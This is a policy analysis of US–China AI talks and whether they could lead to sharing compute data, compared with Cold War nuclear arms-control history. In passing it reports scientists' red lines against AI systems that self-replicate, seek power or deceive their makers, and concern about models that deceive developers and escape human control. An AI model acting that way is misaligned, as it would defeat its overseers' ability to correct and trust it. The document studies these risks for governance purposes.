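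The talks could extend to compute data if the governments tried to agree on which models to test. A common way to identify advanced models is by the amount of computation used to train them, and the European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If Washington and Beijing adopted a similar threshold, they would have to agree on how to count operations, including whether to treat 8-bit and 32-bit arithmetic alike. A text that set these counting rules and also defined "AI chip" and "cluster" would reach level 1 of the transparency scale.

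By early December 2026, the US–China talks had not reached the question of sharing compute data. The published agenda consisted of the risks and benefits of AI, warnings about incidents, testing practices and human control. Neither government had listed data about chips, data centres or training runs as a subject for the dialogue, or published agreed definitions for counting them.

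## Unofficial expert dialogues and what they have proposed on compute

Experts meeting outside government have come closer to discussing compute than the official talks have. In March 2024, two months before officials met in Geneva, scientists from both countries asked governments to register large AI training runs. Developers would report to their own government, so the two governments would still have to agree to share their registers.

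### Brookings and Tsinghua

Fu Ying and John Allen led the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) from its start, the South China Morning Post reported. Fu is a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Allen, a retired American general, was president of Brookings at the time. The participants are specialists in national security technology who meet in neutral countries. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

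The two teams have published parallel glossaries of AI terms. Members of both delegations have also written on military AI, including Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, moderated a public event the teams held in January 2025 (Brookings 2025).

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds of the dialogue. The CISS report contains essays by five Chinese scholars and gives a good idea of what the Chinese side wants from cooperation. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, suggests more expert talks on advanced AI, better communication about major incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks the two countries might one day share some of their testing practices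 for military AI, to strengthen "limited two-way transparency". He focuses on whether the systems work as intended and doesn't mention how much hardware they run on.

Another of the essays discusses computing power as part of national strategy. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that the United States relies on a few leading companies with enormous data centres, while China builds computing networks to spread AI through its economy. Neither he nor his co-authors propose that the two governments exchange figures.

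### Company staff in Geneva, and other meetings

In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, which relays that report, says that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state institutions and that governments knew about the talks.

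The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that usually works on the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, said the main aim was to "underscore the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" of widely used AI models, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). One participant expected later meetings to focus on technical proposals for making AI fit each society's laws and culture. The press accounts do not mention a joint statement, a funder or any discussion of chip numbers.

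The American and Canadian companies could have described how much computing power it takes to train an advanced model. But Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. These were their closest Chinese counterparts, and at least one of them would have had to take part for developers to exchange figures.

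Several other dialogues touch on AI. The May 2024 meeting of experts in Thailand was part of a continuing series, and its participants had close government ties, according to DefenseScoop. Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences run a Track II dialogue on law. In 2025, a much wider meeting in Singapore produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025). More than 100 experts from 11 countries took part, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI site. They agreed on priorities for safety research, which did not require anyone to disclose what their country owns.

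### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced the most specific proposals. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley), Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (both Tsinghua) convened the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the American research non-profit FAR.AI, has hosted the later ones with local partners: the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), the Berggruen Institute in Venice, and two research institutes in Shanghai. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists each statement's signatories and names the hosts, but no funders.

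| Meeting | Signatories | From China | From the United States, among others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, UK, October 2023 | 19 | 4: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences), HongJiang Zhang (BAAI) | Russell; Ed Felten (Princeton); Max Tegmark (MIT) |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | 24 | 13, including Yao, Fu Ying, Zhang Peng (head of the AI company Zhipu) and Li Hang (ByteDance) | Russell; Dawn Song (Berkeley); Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) |
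| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | 31 | 11, including Yao, Fu Ying and Tang Jie (Zhipu) | Russell; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (Carnegie Endowment); Sam Bowman (Anthropic) |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | 32 | 15, including Yao, Fu Ying, and Wei Kai and Hu Naying of a government think tank | Russell; Tegmark; Bowman; Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) |

At Ditchley Park, the scientists recommended that governments monitor large data centres and require developers to register models above a certain level of capability. They also asked companies to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety, a "minimum spending commitment" quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). IDAIS dates the meeting to 31 October, but FAR.AI announced its results on 30 October in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*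 (2023). ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the dates as 18 to 20 October, which is more plausible.

The Beijing statement is best known for its five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive its makers. To enforce them, the scientists wanted "domestic registration of AI training runs above certain thresholds", as summarised in *AI Safety in China #13* by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. If the threshold was an amount of computation, a developer would have to work out how much its planned run needed and tell its government if the run exceeded the threshold.

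In Venice, the scientists extended the idea to international agreements, under which each country's AI safety authority would commit to "model registration and disclosures" and to incident reporting, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Countries could enforce the standards by "conditioning access to markets on compliance", according to the text Noema published as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists also asked for research into ways to verify safety claims, including those made by states.

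By the Shanghai meeting in 2025, the scientists' main concern was AI systems that deceive their developers and escape human control. In their statement, they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. IDAIS's summary of the statement doesn't mention training runs, data centres or chips. The scientists had new evidence of deceptive models, which may be why they concentrated on how models behave rather than the resources needed to build them. IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026.

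### Where the proposals fall on the scale

Most of the scientists' proposals fall short of compute transparency, because the information would stop at the developer's own government.

| Proposal | Who would receive the information | Nearest level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley: register advanced models and monitor large data centres | The government of the country concerned | None, though the records could later supply a list of sites (level 3) |
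| Beijing: register large training runs | The developer's own government | None, though the register could later supply notices of training runs (level 4) |
| Venice: international agreements on model registration and disclosures | National safety authorities; unclear whether they would pass it on | Level 4, if they sent each other advance notice that included the size of the run |
| Venice: research into verification | Researchers | Preparation for level 5 |
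| Shanghai: red lines with an international body to coordinate verification | Possibly that body | Level 5 in form, but the checks would be on models' behaviour |

Domestic registration is still useful because, without a register, Washington would have to ask each company about its training runs before it could tell Beijing anything. With a register, officials could decide how much to share. They might start with the number of runs above the threshold in the past year, which would reveal little about any one company, and share the runs' sizes later.

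The Venice proposal is the most promising of these for compute because it already involves several governments. Its weakness is the word "disclosures", which could mean anything from a notice that a model exists to a full account of how a company trained it. The scientists could agree on the word without settling what either government would have to reveal.

### A glossary without chips

The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries could in principle have reached the first level of the scale, shared definitions. The teams started them because each needed to know exactly what the other meant by its terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* first appeared on 30 August 2024. The American experts added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026.

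Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that at their twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each wrote its own definitions of nine of them. The American side defined catastrophic risk, for example, as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable.

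The American glossary has no entries for AI chips, data centres, computing power or training runs, and nothing else in it would help anyone count computing power. The word "cluster" appears, but it refers to a swarm of robots that coordinate their movements. "Transparency" means how much information people have about an AI system they are using. The definition of dual-use technology includes "high-end electronics", which could cover AI chips, but it doesn't specify which ones.

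The glossary would fall short of level 1 even if it covered these subjects. The two teams publish separate definitions for comparison and don't try to agree on a single one. Brookings also says that none of its definitions is official, whereas level 1 requires a text that both governments have adopted.

The teams could still apply the same method to compute. They might start with the term "training run". Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training and another 4 × 10²⁵ for a second stage that teaches it to solve problems. Under a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have to report the model if the two stages counted as one run, but not if they counted as two. Each side could write down its own rule, and comparing the rules would show officials what they had to settle.

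### Two studies of what the countries could discuss

Two papers from 2025 examine which subjects the United States and China could cooperate on. One compares what the two countries' governments and companies have written about AI, and the other compares the risks of working together on different kinds of research.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including laws, government standards and company papers. The researchers read them line by line in the original languages and extracted 430 passages, which they sorted by the risk or governance method discussed. Two of the researchers then independently judged whether the countries' positions on each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and discussed any disagreements until they agreed.

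They found moderate overlap on licensing and registration, but only weak overlap on information disclosure and "input controls", a category that normally covers data and computing hardware. They found strong overlap in concern about transparency to users, but that means telling customers how an AI service works, so it isn't a reason to hope for compute transparency.

The registration systems also differ more than "moderate overlap" suggests. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. China requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file details of the algorithm and a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration. A small model with many users may therefore need to register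 in China, while a very large unreleased one may not. Chinese legal scholars have proposed changes that would bring the systems closer, as registration could depend on a model's capability or the compute used to develop it.

Of the study's 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch. Biden's order supplied much of the American evidence but was no longer in force when the study came out. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect more continuity in areas such as technical standards and export controls. Their proposal for Track II talks on compute thresholds and model registration is still reasonable, but the American participants would now have to explain a system their government has abandoned.

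The other paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), considers four areas: verification methods, shared protocols, research infrastructure and the testing of models. For each, it assesses whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm. It concludes that verification research and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation. This is a reasoned judgement, and the paper does not report an experiment or try to measure the benefits.

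Bucknall and colleagues use compute as one example. A method for proving how much computation a training run used would probably not help anyone build a better model, so the first two risks are low. Inspections are riskier, because an inspector counting chips could also learn about a data centre's security systems and hardware weaknesses. A country that helped design the measuring equipment might hide a back door in it to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing such equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

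Joint research on verification can start long before either country discloses anything. For example, a Chinese and an American university could test a monitoring device on a few dozen rented chips without either government learning anything about the other's data centres. If the device worked, the two governments would have one less reason to refuse to share compute data later.

The papers are not independent of the scientists' dialogues. Saad Siddiqui, a lead author of both papers, works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Bengio and Robert Trager of Oxford, both regular IDAIS signatories, are among the second paper's co-authors. This overlap doesn't make the papers' analysis wrong, but their agreement with the IDAIS statements shouldn't count as two separate groups of experts reaching the same conclusion.

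### How the ideas could reach governments

Briefings are the best-documented way these dialogues have reached policymakers. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). They met senior officials again in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the World AI Conference opened in the city the day after that meeting ended, with remarks by Premier Li Qiang. In Venice, the scientists gave their statement to a group of policymakers. Tsinghua AIR names only one of them, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

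These accounts come from the organisers and their partners. They don't name the Chinese officials or describe anything the officials did afterwards. IDAIS reports no comparable meeting with senior American officials, and it has held none of its four meetings in the United States. If the proposals have reached the White House, they probably got there through individual scientists.

Participants who took the ideas with them into office are harder to find. Fu, Allen and Kahl had left their government posts before they took part in the events described here. They could still call former colleagues but no longer made decisions.

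Many of the Chinese experts work closely with their government. CISS does research for several ministries, including the foreign and science ministries, which both sent officials to Geneva in 2024. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed the Shanghai statement, work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. That ministry would probably help compile any national compute figure. Wei and Hu could easily tell the right officials about a proposal on compute, though the Shanghai statement does not appear to have contained one.

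Chinese experts have also helped to create the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has government backing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to years of work by a small group of policy advocates in China. Members of the country's AI community had taken part in international forums such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The association gives foreign AI safety institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to. Its creation is better evidence of the experts' influence on Chinese institutions than on China's negotiations with Washington.

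Similar wording in an official text is weaker evidence, because the official text and the dialogue statement may both draw on an older source. Li Qiang called human control of AI a red line in Davos in January 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, two months before the scientists issued their red lines in Beijing. Biden signed his executive order, which included a reporting requirement for large models, on the same day that FAR.AI announced the Ditchley statement. His officials must have drafted the requirement earlier, when people were already discussing the idea.

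The most suggestive match between an unofficial proposal and official plans came in 2026. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, Xiao recommended better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. By November, both were part of Washington's plans for the official dialogue. Qi's essay outlines a short form for incident messages, with entries for the time, the sector affected, the likely culprit and the containment steps taken.

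These discussions may have influenced the American plans, since Brookings participants had presumably heard similar ideas in earlier rounds. But hotlines are an obvious suggestion for rivals who fear accidents, and neither government has credited the expert dialogue. Qi writes that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact", and China-US Focus says they laid "an important foundation" for the government dialogue, but neither source gives an example of an official decision that the experts changed.

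### Objections to the dialogues, and the organisers' replies

The people at these meetings can't commit their governments. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, says the experts' role is to keep communication going and build a consensus "that can eventually support official talks". *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that publishing a summary can itself help. If people in both countries know that experts on the other side worry about the same risks, they have less reason to fear that the other side won't match their precautions.

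Unofficial dialogues work well for setting rules on how to count compute, since officials could adopt a text that experts had drafted. They work less well for sharing national totals, because most of the scholars don't have the figures, and company staff who know their own employer's numbers usually don't have permission to share them.

Critics also doubt that Chinese experts can depart far from official policy. Xiao responds that, in her experience, many experts on both sides share similar concerns "regardless of political differences". Her essay partly supports the critics, though, because she asks Washington to change its attitude and doesn't criticize Beijing. American participants are freer to disagree publicly with their government, so the two delegations may not be equally frank.

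However, Chinese experts have endorsed proposals that would place real demands on developers. Thirteen signed the Beijing statement, which calls for registration. Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, wants scientists to work out independent checks that don't expose trade secrets or model weights (a trained model's internal settings). Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* frames the question as whether trust should rest on goodwill or on mechanisms that give deceivers more to lose. If these experts stay close to official policy, their signatures are useful evidence of what Beijing might tolerate. But registration with the Chinese government is an easy case, because Beijing already requires it of some AI services. A Chinese expert's proposal to send the register to Washington would be a much better test of what Beijing might tolerate.

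Participants could also give away knowledge that helps the other side. An engineer explaining how to verify a training run might reveal how her company connects its chips. Bucknall and colleagues recommend choosing subjects where both sides already know the facts, and note that academics who work with foreign partners normally have to check sanctions lists and export rules first. These precautions protect formal research projects better than informal conversations.

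Secrecy makes the risk harder to judge. According to IAPS, keeping participants' names private can help people attend and speak freely, but it can also make a dialogue less credible. The paper suggests announcing only some of the names as a compromise. Outsiders know roughly who attended the Geneva meetings in 2023, but they cannot check what the company staff told their Chinese counterparts. A group drafting rules for counting compute could avoid most of this problem by working only from chipmakers' published specifications.

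## Does dialogue lead to data exchange? The argument and the historical record

Supporters of talks between rivals often present them as a first step. When American and Soviet officials agreed on a hotline, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that larger measures would follow. Sullivan made a similar case for the Lima statement in 2024. By the same argument, talks about AI will eventually lead Washington and Beijing to exchange data about their chips, even if neither government plans to now.

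The argument has five premises:

1. Talks give the two sides shared terms and people to call.
2. Once leaders endorse a principle, each side wants proof that the other is keeping it.
3. A channel for emergency warnings grows into routine notification.
4. Ideas that unofficial experts work out pass into official proposals.
5. Both governments come to prefer disclosure to guessing about each other.

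Dialogue could lead to data exchange by several routes, and some don't need all five premises. For example, an incident channel could grow into regular notices of training runs without help from scholars. But every route needs the fifth premise, because a government that prefers secrecy can stop at any point. Whether that premise holds for compute depends on what each country would gain or lose. The other four are about how diplomacy works, and the history of nuclear weapons offers a way to test them.

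### The hotline, SALT and the INF Treaty

American and Soviet officials signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The US government thought the two sides should generally keep the line for emergencies, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The agreement did not require either side to tell the other anything about its weapons.

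The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. They led to two agreements, which the US and Soviet leaders signed on 26 May 1972. One limited missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side counted the other's launchers itself, mainly from satellites, without sending inspectors.

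On 18 June 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a second treaty, SALT II, along with an agreed data base, a short document in which each government stated how many weapons it had of each type the treaty limited. The United States declared 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, including 550 for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The compute equivalent would be a national total, level 2 on the transparency scale. Both sides still relied on their own surveillance to check the figures, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out.

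The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 8 December 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km and required the two countries to destroy 2,692 of them. Its memorandum on the data base gives the number of missiles and launchers at each operating base and includes site diagrams with coordinates. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists five types of on-site inspection. The equivalent for compute would be a list of sites (level 3) and inspection (level 5).

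| Date | Agreement | Data each side had to give | Time since the previous step | Time since the hotline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline | None | – | – |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I agreements | No agreed inventory | 8 years 11 months | 8 years 11 months |
| 18 June 1979 | SALT II and its data base | Totals for each type of weapon | 7 years 1 month | 16 years |
| 8 December 1987 | INF Treaty | Numbers and locations, with inspections | 8 years 6 months | 24 years 6 months |

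The closest AI counterpart to the 1963 hotline is the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. At the Cold War pace, the two countries would exchange national chip totals in September 2042, and site lists with inspections in March 2051. Counting from the start of negotiations gives an earlier date. The SALT talks took nine years and seven months to reach an agreed data base, and the same interval from the Geneva meeting of May 2024 ends in December 2033. The Cold War intervals depended a lot on events outside the negotiations, so these dates are not forecasts.

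### What else changed between 1963 and 1987

Spy satellites were still new in 1963. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could both photograph missile silos from orbit, and the Soviet Union had built enough missiles to bargain as an equal. The Interim Agreement limited launchers, which satellites could photograph, but did not count warheads.

Between 1972 and 1979, American politicians and analysts argued about whether Moscow was keeping to the first agreements. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, written as SALT II neared completion, reports that some observers considered verifiability perhaps the most important test of the package. This supports the second premise, since a limit on launchers led people to ask for proof. The demand for proof could also damage an agreement. When Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986, his complaints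 about Soviet violations included the encryption of missile-test data, which had made the tests harder for Americans to monitor.

The largest changes came between SALT II and the INF Treaty. After the Soviet Union deployed new intermediate-range missiles, NATO decided in 1979 to station American ones in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Soviet Union then had American missiles aimed at it, and its leaders badly wanted them removed. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and began to make the state less secretive.

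Progress on verification was quick after that. Moscow accepted intrusive inspections in principle around the time of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Washington presented its detailed verification plan on 4 March 1987, and by July the Soviet side had agreed in principle to exchange data and admit inspectors, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. This change took about nine months and had not happened in the 23 years after the hotline was set up.

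That timing counts against the precursor argument. If years of contact had gradually made the governments more willing to disclose, disclosure would probably have increased each year. Instead, it stalled and then increased quickly when a new leader wanted a deal. The earlier talks still helped, because in 1987 both governments had officials who knew how to define a launcher and write a limit on it. NTI describes the INF Treaty as an example for later agreements, including the START I treaty on long-range weapons. Shared terms and contacts therefore made disclosure faster once the leaders had decided on it, which supports a weaker version of the first premise.

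Statements of principle that set no limits did less to bring about data exchange. In 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and the INF Treaty followed two years later. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month, and Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow. Nobody could have checked compliance with the statement by counting anything, so it didn't create a demand for data on either occasion.

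The hotline changed less than one would expect from the third premise. Washington and Moscow modernised it under agreements in 1971, 1984 and 1988. The 1984 agreement added fax machines so that leaders could send maps and charts, but the line was still a way for heads of government to reach each other in a crisis.

Routine notification developed alongside the hotline. On the day they agreed to the 1971 upgrade, the American and Soviet governments also promised advance notice of some missile launches. In 1987 they agreed to open a permanent centre in each capital for exchanging notices, and these centres later handled the notices required by the INF Treaty. Each arrangement needed its own negotiation, and neither came from officials gradually putting more information on the emergency line. A defender of the third premise could still argue that the hotline made it possible for the governments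 to consider these arrangements.

### The seismic stations near Semipalatinsk

The best example supporting the fourth premise began on 28 May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor both countries' nuclear test sites. Two days earlier, Reagan had announced that the SALT limits would no longer determine the size of American forces, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

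The scientists wanted to show that a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and instruments close to the site can pick up explosions too small for distant instruments to identify. In July, American seismologists placed about a dozen devices in the hills near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that this was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site.

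By November, NRDC's scientists had instruments running around the site at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. Soviet workers had almost finished permanent stations there, with boreholes about 90 metres deep. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the equipment planned for them would detect explosions of a few tons. The limit on tests at the time was 150 kilotons, tens of thousands of times larger. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions in the region to find out how sensitive the stations were.

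The Soviet authorities were more open with NRDC, a private American organisation, than Washington was with Soviet scientists. NRDC had also promised stations around the American test site in Nevada, and Soviet seismologists were supposed to help choose the locations. Reagan's government made their access conditional on watching a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of its preferred measuring device. The Soviet side declined, and NRDC chose the American sites without them.

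NRDC credits the project with helping to persuade the House of Representatives to vote on 8 August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. Congress dropped the measure in October, days before the Reykjavik summit. A treaty banning all nuclear tests did not follow until 1996, and the United States has never ratified it. According to van der Vink and Paine, good measurements didn't settle the argument sooner because opponents of a ban exaggerated the uncertainties in seismic monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw. Official talks on verifying nuclear tests had been going on since 1982 and had produced new procedures by 1990.

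The stations' effect on the INF Treaty is harder to judge. Moscow accepted intrusive inspection of its missiles within a few months of letting the seismologists in, so Soviet officials may have learned from the project that foreigners could work near a secret site without disaster. But the Soviet leadership was looking for a good idea when the scientists proposed theirs, and decided to support the project before it could show much. The Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party endorsed it on 9 July 1986. Its *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) put Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, in charge and ordered the party's propaganda department to arrange an interview in *Pravda* and a television report.

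Other efforts by scientists were less successful. In 1946, Robert Oppenheimer helped draft a plan for international control of nuclear weapons based on sharing nuclear knowledge among all nations. According to Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019), it failed mainly because American and Soviet interests conflicted. In 1958, experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met in Geneva and agreed on a way to police a test ban, but new data soon exposed loopholes in it.

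The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who led the American team in a follow-up round in 1959, concluded that separating the science from the politics had been "essentially a failure". Whenever the experts disagreed, the Soviet side argued that verification would be easy and the American side that it would be hard, just as their governments did. The partial test ban of 1963 came after Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rethought the Cold War following the missile crisis. Panofsky still thought the treaty's ban on tests in space relied heavily on the 1959 talks, so the experts' work was useful once the politicians wanted it.

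### American visitors in China's weapons laboratories

In a history for *The Foreign Service Journal*, Yanliang Pan writes that a Chinese physicist arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including the Lop Nur test site. The visitors learned the depth of the test tunnels and the type of rock around them, which later allowed the United States to estimate the power of China's nuclear weapons more precisely.

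Regular exchanges began in the mid-1990s. At the State Department's request, the laboratories at Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos set up a programme with their Chinese counterparts, chiefly the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes it as unofficial, though officials on both sides supervised it closely. Six American departments and agencies had seats on the oversight group.

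The largest project was a demonstration near Beijing, planned for July 1998, of how to guard and track nuclear material. The Chinese provided the room, the material and some of the measuring equipment, and the Americans provided sensors and accounting software. Working on it gave scientists from both countries the shared methods and personal contacts that the first premise predicts. A workshop on export controls in August 1997 also encouraged the Chinese scientists to seek more influence at home, and one told the Americans that "the government has to listen to us".

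The programme also showed the limits of Chinese openness. In 1996, the Americans proposed that scientists from both countries jointly analyse the vibrations from mine blasts, so that nobody would mistake one for a nuclear test. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's tests, refused because the data might accidentally reveal the size of past explosions. That fear was reasonable, given what the earlier visitors had learned about the tunnels. A Chinese official might similarly worry that a seemingly harmless chip count would reveal something else.

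Washington ended the exchanges. On 25 May 1999, a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secrets about seven American warheads. It alleged that the exchanges had given Chinese visitors opportunities to target American weapons scientists. Di Capua, who worked at Livermore, one of the laboratories under suspicion, replied in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999) that everyone involved had recognised the risk from the start and that the committee had ignored the precautions. He says in the abstract that the programme was only beginning to produce benefits when the allegations led to its suspension.

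Panofsky, who had opened talks with Chinese nuclear scientists in 1988, objected that the committee hadn't weighed the costs of scientific cooperation against its benefits (*Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*). Beijing denied stealing anything. In 2014, the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing that the two countries should resume the laboratory exchanges (Nextgov, *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*).

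Wang thinks that before the exchanges ended, the dialogue Panofsky started may have helped persuade Beijing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and sign the test ban in 1996. Those were real commitments, and the test ban came with a monitoring network. Expert contacts between the United States and China have therefore probably contributed to official decisions at least once, although the evidence comes mainly from the American participants.

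### Notices and hotlines between the two militaries

In August 2014, a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol plane. That November, the two countries' defence ministries agreed on two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet. *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (Zhou, 2015) called the memoranda the first confidence-building measures the two militaries had managed to conclude.

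The notification memorandum is an unusually direct test of the third premise because the two sides planned for it to grow gradually. They would start with a voluntary arrangement, then add annexes to make notices more frequent and extensive. The first annex covered new defence policies and strategies, including official white papers, and allowed briefings on the day of publication. The second covered invitations to watch military exercises, which the host should send at least eight weeks ahead. Officers would meet every year to review the notices and discuss improvements.

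Neither side should show the other's notices to third parties without written approval from the side that sent them, so outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement has worked. CSIS's *In Confidence*, by Mira Rapp-Hooper and Bonnie Glaser, concluded that the best available sign of success would be hearing very little. It also reported that, in the first attempts to extend the arrangement, the Americans wanted notice of missile launches and some Chinese officers wanted notice of American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither side accepted the other's proposal, but in September 2015 the two governments added an annex on how to use the defence telephone link in a crisis.

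That link has often failed when the United States tried to use it. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused the call and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official, had complained in 2021 that earlier calls had rung for hours in an empty room. The two defence chiefs did not talk for about 18 months, until the spring of 2024 (Liang and Kuramitsu, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, 2024).

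The equipment worked in 2023, but Beijing refused to talk because it was angry. The new AI incident channel could have the same problem, and a channel that nobody answers in a crisis is unlikely to become a source of routine data.

### The nuclear talks of November 2023

On 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit, American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. The Americans proposed notifying each other of missile launches, setting up a crisis hotline and avoiding accidents in space. The United States had wanted launch notices since at least the discussions over the 2014 memorandum, but nine years of incremental diplomacy had not secured them. By May 2024, China had given no substantive reply and had declined another meeting.

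On 17 July 2024, just over eight months after the talks, Beijing announced that it was putting off another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Liang (2024) reports in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* that in the previous two months Washington had announced a possible sale of $300 million in aircraft parts and approved $360 million in drones and munitions. According to AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024), a State Department spokesman said that China had followed Russia in refusing to discuss arms control with Washington while they had other disputes.

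The AI talks did not stop when Beijing suspended the nuclear talks. Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed a month later on a second round, and the Lima statement followed in November, so Beijing doesn't always suspend everything at once. During the suspension, in September 2024, it also gave Washington some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, though giving notice voluntarily does not oblige a government to do so again.

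In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, complained that China's arsenal had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations and no controls", according to AP's *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026). The United States and China have since held quiet talks about an American allegation that China carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020, which Beijing denies.

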